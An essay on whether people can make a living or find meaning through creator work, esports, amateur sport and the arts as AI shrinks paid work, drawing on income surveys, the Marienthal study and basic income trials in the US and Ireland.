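Videos, podcasts and newsletters are a good test of whether people can make a living in a small niche, because anyone can start one and almost every interest has a niche. Survey results differ on how many creators manage this. In a large 2026 survey reported by TheWrap, two-thirds of creators earned less than $10,000 a year, and 62% said content was not their main source of income. The Influencer Marketing Factory, an agency that sells creators' services to brands, found a larger middle tier. In its 2026 report, 48.7% of creators earned under $10,000, 45.6% earned between $10,000 and $100,000, and 5.7% earned more.

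Average earnings can overstate what a typical creator makes. A survey of 300 creators found average earnings of $44,293, according to TheWrap's *Creators’ Average Annual Income Is Less Than $45,000 Despite Industry Boom*, but a few high earners can pull up the average of such a small group. Wadford (2024), in *Does a little bit of gig go a long way?*, found in Bank of America deposit data that creators earned on average only 20% as much as a typical full-time American employee. The data exclude money that creators receive through other banks and include many people who post as a hobby.

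The share of the same bank's customers with income from creating content rose from just over 0.10% in 2019 to 0.25% in 2021, then fell to 0.20% by 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The bank attributed the decline partly to brands paying for fewer partnerships and partly to tougher competition. This resembles what Rosen and Sanderson expected, since some people left when the money got worse. But they left while the job market was strong, and creators with no decent job to return to might keep posting for very little.

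Some niches leave more income for people below the top than others. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) compares the earnings of creators on Patreon, where fans pay a monthly subscription, by the platform where the creators have their audience. It measures how much of each group's earnings follow a power law, a pattern in which a few people at the top earn vastly more than the rest. The share was about 55% for creators with audiences on the streaming site Twitch and 47% for those on YouTube, but only 5% for those on Twitter/X. The Twitter/X group also had a high median income, and its extreme incomes were confined to the very top, so people in the middle did relatively well.

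Even in a niche, audience size matters more for earnings than a close bond with fans. In the large 2026 survey, earnings were more closely tied to followers and views than to engagement (comments, shares and likes). Brands mostly pay for reach, so a creator with 3,000 devoted followers is usually better off if those followers pay her directly.

### New games

Video games create new contests faster than any older sport can, and many more people enter than the prizes can support. More than 40 million people tried to qualify for the first Fortnite World Cup in 2019. At most 200, or about one in 200,000, reached the finals. Each finalist won at least $50,000, and the solo champion, 16-year-old Kyle Giersdorf, won $3 million. Most of the others risked little, since they played a free game in their spare time. Players who train full-time risk much more, because esports careers often end by the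 mid-twenties and skill at one game may not carry over to the next.

Team leagues give a few players steadier pay. North America's main league for the game League of Legends shrank from ten teams to eight in 2024, which left 40 starting places. Those places exist only as long as the game's owner and the teams' investors want to run the league.

A game's owner can also change the prize money very quickly. The International, the main tournament for Dota 2, had a prize fund of $40 million in 2021, and the five winners shared $18.2 million. Most of the fund came from sales of an in-game pass to players each summer. After Valve, which owns the game, dropped the pass in 2023, the fund fell to about $3 million.

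## Can people find meaningful professions in an economy centred on leisure?

By 2023 the Dota 2 prize fund was less than a tenth of its 2021 level, but people with no chance of winning it kept playing. Most people who do sport, music or drama also earn nothing from it. A shortage of paid places therefore need not leave people without worthwhile things to do. How much the shortage matters depends on what people get from a profession apart from the wage.

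### An activity, a role and a job

A profession usually combines an activity that matters to the person, a role that other people rely on and enough income to live on. Many occupations offer only one or two of these.

| | Matters to the person | Others rely on it | Pays a living |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA player | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Gaelic footballer for an Irish county | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amateur marathon runner | Yes | Rarely | No |
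| Office cleaner | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |

County Gaelic footballers are stars, but they receive no salary. The final of their main competition fills Croke Park in Dublin, which holds about 82,000 people, and whole counties care about the result. The sport's rules keep players amateur, so they train in the evenings and work as teachers or electricians during the day. They can play and have this public role without pay because another job supports them.

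AI threatens the activities themselves less than the roles or paid jobs they provide. Engines didn't stop people playing chess, and the amateur designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were proud of games that customers valued less than the AI's. A role survives if other people want that particular person, or at least a human, to fill it. A county team can't replace its goalkeeper with a robot, but a studio can generate the voice of a hotel receptionist. Paid jobs are the most exposed, because even audiences who insist on human performers provide a living for few of them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued human roles, and argues that employment counts alone can't show how well a society is coping.

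### Keynes's fifteen hours

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold by about 2030. He thought people would still want some work to feel content, so he suggested sharing out what remained in a fifteen-hour week. He expected that learning to use free time would be harder than sharing out the work. He quoted the epitaph of a charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever while others sang psalms. Keynes replied that only the singers would find such a life tolerable, and that few people can sing.

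Keynes thought the rich of his day, who had an income but no duties, had mostly failed to use their leisure well. He expected ordinary people to do better with practice, and to honour those who could teach them to enjoy the day. That would give coaches, music teachers and choir leaders an important role, although Keynes didn't say who would pay them.

Income per head in Britain and the United States has risen roughly as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than thirty hours a week, twice the fifteen he expected. His essay partly explains why. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from needs they feel only because meeting them makes them superior to others, and he accepted that the second kind might have no limit. Someone who wants a house in the best street has to keep up with the other bidders, however rich everyone becomes.

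People also took much of their extra leisure as longer retirement, as the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) points out in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. He expects AI to strengthen this pattern of intense work followed by leisure late in life. He rejects the idea of mass unemployment and predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, because they will have to rebuild universities, charities and governments around AI. He expects many jobs in collecting data for AI systems, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology.

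Cowen is less hopeful about careers like his own. He expects there to be fewer intellectuals and musicians, though each would matter more, and thinks companies, religious bodies, rich patrons and spouses would support them. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before, because he expects physical presence to matter more. A beginner without his reputation would find that much harder to do.

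In his talk, he mainly argues that people will have useful work for decades, and much of his evidence is his own experience of being busier. His argument therefore answers the question of meaning for the period of rebuilding. He allows that in some very distant future people might sit around playing the flute.

### Games as the ideal life

The philosopher Bernard Suits tried to imagine that distant future. In *The Grasshopper* (reissued in 2014), he defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole. The rules forbid the easiest method, carrying it there and dropping it in, and the golfer accepts them because golf would not exist without them.

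In Suits's Utopia, machines supply everything people want. One character misses useful work, so he builds houses even though he could have one for nothing. Choosing the difficult way for its own sake makes his carpentry a game. Science becomes a game too if a computer already holds all the answers. Suits thought game-playing was central to an ideal life, but the book ends in doubt. Its hero, a grasshopper, has a vision of people who decide that their lives are worthless if they are only playing, and who convince themselves that the houses really need building.

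The philosopher John Danaher thinks people could accept a life centred on leisure. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. His chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) admits that many people enjoy their jobs but objects to the system those jobs belong to, which he thinks gives employers too much power, makes incomes insecure and takes over people's free time. He argues that each person has good reason to take a job, but that everyone doing so keeps the system going.

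Automation creates a difficulty for Danaher's argument because machines that remove dull jobs may also take over science and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. He therefore recommends activities whose value doesn't depend on their results. A game may achieve nothing outside itself, but people gain real skills and friendships from it. A chess master or a blacksmith can find fulfilment in doing something difficult well, and Danaher thinks the need to earn money often gets in the way of this.

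This argument supports meaningful lives more than meaningful professions. Danaher says that traditional crafts are already close to games, since machines can make a sword or a table more efficiently, and that they would be games if people did not do them for money. By the same reasoning, a Sunday league player plays a better kind of sport than a professional does. Danaher assumes that a basic income, or something like it, would pay for food and housing.

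He accepts that people would still chase fame, but points to the amateurs who play every week because they love the game. Most of those amateurs also have jobs, so their example shows that games go well alongside work, but not that games could replace it. *Work, Play, Reality*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, questions whether people value games mainly for achievement. If they mostly value the play, games might fill their time without replacing the satisfaction of having done something that mattered.

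The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the problem of finding meaning into shallow and deep redundancy, according to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024). In shallow redundancy, machines do only the paid work, and Bostrom thinks a better leisure culture could solve the problem, with an education that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, machines make almost all effort unnecessary, for example because tiny robots keep people's bodies fit while they sleep. AI could then set people challenges, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Hammerton finds the case for a leisure culture persuasive, but notes that Bostrom never settles how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

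Sport may need less artificial help than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of playing in a World Cup. The player makes a real difference to other people because those people have chosen to care about the result, even if winning is useless in every other way. The reviewer doubts that sport would stay interesting if scientists could predict a weightlifter's results exactly from genes and training. This objection is strong for weightlifting but much weaker for football, where the reviewer concedes that a model could only give odds. People still watch football even though bookmakers already offer odds on it.

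### What a job supplies besides money

The best-known evidence against a life without work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief. Although people had far more free time, they did less with it. Library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men struggled to account for their days, and one wrote on his time sheet only that midday had come round. Women stayed busy with housework.

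Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides money: a daily structure, regular contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and activity that a person can't easily put off. A choir or a football team can provide all five, but usually for a few hours a week and only to people with the drive to join and keep going, whereas a job also provides them to people who would never have organised them for themselves.

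Marienthal resembles an economy without work in that almost the whole village was idle together. But its people were also poor and getting poorer, and they expected to need jobs again. The study therefore can't show how much of their apathy came from idleness and how much from hunger and worry.

Later research separates these causes a little better. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined hundreds of studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Some of the damage seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more people around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans into retirement and found that their life satisfaction rose once they counted as pensioners,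 although their days had hardly changed.

Retirement is closer to the AI scenario, because pensioners aren't expected to work. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired, which is encouraging for people with dull or exhausting jobs. But pensioners have decades of work to look back on, and they live among people who still produce what they need. A 20-year-old who never had a career might not gain the same sense of purpose.

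People may not need much work to get its benefits. Using a survey of more than 70,000 people in Britain, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that the risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% when people moved from unemployment or full-time parenting into a job of up to eight hours a week. Longer hours brought no further gain, so Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be more than enough by that measure. However, these people lived in a country where having a job is normal, and some will have taken short jobs because their mental health was already improving.

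Stevenson's most useful comparison is with American housewives. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners replaced much of their labour while their husbands still earned wages. Standards of housework rose at first, and mothers in 1965 still did 32 hours of it a week, more than both parents combined do now. Many women felt the work had lost its purpose, which the writer Betty Friedan described in 1963 as "the problem that has no name". Friedan wanted women to find new roles in education, public life, creative work and paid employment. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to about 60% by the end of the century.

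Stevenson takes this as a sign that people can rebuild meaning after machines take over their work, and she wants society to give more recognition to carers, coaches, volunteers and artists. But paid work was a large part of how housewives rebuilt meaning, and an economy without enough jobs couldn't offer it.

### Money without the work

If AI's owners or a government paid everyone an income, at least the shortage of money would disappear. Experiments with unconditional payments give some idea of what people would do next. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest recent American trial. Two non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old when they joined, and the larger payment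 raised recipients' household income by about 40%.

People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. According to time diaries kept on a phone app, most of the freed time went on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second and third.

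The trial gives little support to the fear that people with a free income would stop working, or to the hope that they would take up demanding projects. But its conditions were very different from those in a society that needs nobody's work. A person can't easily live on $1,000 a month, and everyone knew that the payments would end, so giving up a career would have been reckless. Friends and neighbours were still at work during the day. The gain in well-being was short-lived, but larger sums may have a more lasting effect. Swedish lottery players who won big prizes were still more satisfied with their lives when Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed them 5 to 22 years later.

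From August 2022 to February 2026, Ireland paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, picked at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants, with a control group of about 1,000 (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*). Recipients spent more time on their art, produced more and felt less anxious (Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, 2026, *Minister O'Donovan invites applications for the New Basic Income for the Arts*). The government's evaluation also found that their monthly income from art rose by more than €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280.

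The American recipients took more leisure, while the Irish ones did more of their own work, probably because the Irish scheme chose people who already had an activity they cared about but too little time for it. Money can free people to pursue a vocation they already have but may not help them find one. The Irish results also rely on artists' own reports, and members of the control group knew they had missed out, which may have made them gloomier.

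Irish officials estimated that the pilot returned €1.39 in social benefits for every euro spent, according to Particle's *Ireland Makes Artists' Basic Income Permanent, Applications Open in May* (2026). Nearly €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits came from putting a money value on recipients' improved well-being, and audiences' enjoyment made up much less. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the income was good for artists than that the public wanted more art. It may also overstate the lasting benefit if the improvement in well-being fades, as it did in the American trial. Baker reports that the final evaluation is still unpublished.

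Neither trial can show whether work itself adds something that money doesn't. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested this in refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees had very few chances to work. They randomly assigned 745 people to receive weekly cash, do simple work for the same amount, or be in a control group. The workers' psychological well-being improved much more than that of the cash-only group. About 66% of the workers said they would carry on for a time without pay.

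A recent trial in Marienthal provides similar evidence. From 2020, Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the old mill village. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more income, more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health didn't change. Only a few dozen people took part, but the improvements closely match Jahoda's list.

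Of these cases, the refugee camps come closest to a place where outside employers need almost nobody. But refugees have lost their homes as well as their work, and they may have valued the job partly as a break from the camp. It is also unclear how long the satisfaction would last if workers came to believe that the tasks were pointless and a machine could do them for free, a worry that Suits's grasshopper shared.

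### First place, a better time and a place in the team

A society that replaced jobs with contests couldn't make everyone successful, because first place is a positional good. In a ten-team league, the average team wins as often as it loses, even if every team doubles its training. People whose sense of worth depends on finishing above others would be competing for a fixed supply of high ranks, and smaller leagues would only partly help.

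Mastery isn't limited in this way. A runner who cuts her marathon time from five hours to four has improved even if she still finishes 20,000th, and nobody else has to run slower for it. Mastery isn't wholly free of rank, though, because most people judge their skill partly by comparison. A pianist who is pleased with her progress may be less pleased after hearing a child who plays better.

Belonging doesn't have to depend on rank. A choir's altos rely on one another even if the choir never wins anything. A second choir across town takes nothing from the first, whereas a second World Cup would greatly reduce the value of the original. In Japanese survey data described by Stevenson, people who volunteered or took part in their community reported much more *ikigai* (whatever makes life worth living), and income mattered less for *ikigai* than for general life satisfaction. This is only a correlation,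 and people who already find life worthwhile may be more likely to volunteer, but it fits the idea that being useful to a few people matters more than being admired by many.

Helping people belong to a team is also easier than making them famous, but it takes other people's time. Someone has to book the hall, referee the match and notice when a member stops coming. Others rely on these roles, and a club creates far more of them than it does paid jobs.

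### Paying for the roles

A country could pay for such roles in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides that a role deserves money.

| | Public money per person per year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy of $7 an hour, full time | $14,000 | Customers, by paying the rest |
| Basic income at the American trial's level | $12,000 | Nobody, since everyone receives it |
| Irish basic income for artists | €16,900 | Officials check eligibility, then chance |
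| Irish Arts Council bursaries | About €16,700 on average | The Arts Council |
| Club membership fees | None | Members |

Ozimek prefers a wage subsidy because he believes that work matters for well-being beyond the pay. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, he argues that extra growth would make redistribution affordable, so the obstacle is political, and that keeping people in work is the harder problem. Because customers still have to pay part of the wage, a subsidy still shows whether anyone wants the service. It becomes expensive if customers pay very little. If a cleaning robot held a person's wage down to 50 cents an hour, raising it to $15 would cost the government $14.50 an hour, or $29,000 a year. The government would then be paying for almost the whole job, as it would under the Austrian scheme. A subsidy makes more sense for a drama teacher, whose customers value having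 a human there.

A basic income lets people choose their own activity without having to prove that it is useful, but it doesn't create a role for them. Paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would also cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP, before any savings on other benefits. The payment would still be less than most of them earn now.

Supporting only artists costs far less than paying every adult. Ireland has made its scheme for artists permanent and will again pay €325 a week to 2,000 of them for three years. The government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments, or about €6 per resident (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). Paying the same amount to each of Ireland's roughly 4.2 million adults would cost about €71 billion a year, around 2,000 times as much.

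Choosing by lottery avoids the winner-take-most problem, because the scheme pays a little-known poet as much as a famous one, but places are still scarce. Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people applied for the 2,000 places and that an artist can receive the payment in only three years out of every six. Somebody also has to decide who counts as an artist. The department's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) excludes amateur and aspiring artists, although recent graduates can apply. By early December officials had selected 1,247 people. Baker reports that 166 rejected applicants appealed and 150 of them lost. Some complained in *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) that the process was "maddening" and lacked transparency.

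The dispute would be far larger in a country where most people had no other work. A basic income for artists goes to people because they are professionals, so it works best while professionals are a small group that officials can identify. If millions of people spent their days painting or singing, an extra €16,900 a year would depend on whether each person was classed as an artist or a hobbyist.

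Grants awarded by a jury reintroduce ranking among artists. Ireland's Arts Council recently awarded €4.3 million to 258 artists, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Five Mayo artists awarded funding through bursary award scheme* (2026). The average grant is almost the same as a year of basic income, but the council chooses the applicants it thinks strongest. These grants can sustain work that the market ignores, such as experimental theatre, but they can also favour the panel's tastes.

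Clubs need the least government involvement. Germany has about 86,000 sports clubs with more than 28 million memberships, and volunteers do most of the work. Membership fees pay for only a few professionals. If 200 members each pay €250 a year, the fees cover one coach at €50,000 and leave nothing for a pitch. If everyone in a town of 10,000 joined one such club, the fees would support 50 coaches, or one resident in 200. If everyone joined four, they would support one in 50. The other residents could still captain teams, referee, keep the accounts or run the under-tens, but they would need income from elsewhere, partly to pay their membership fees.
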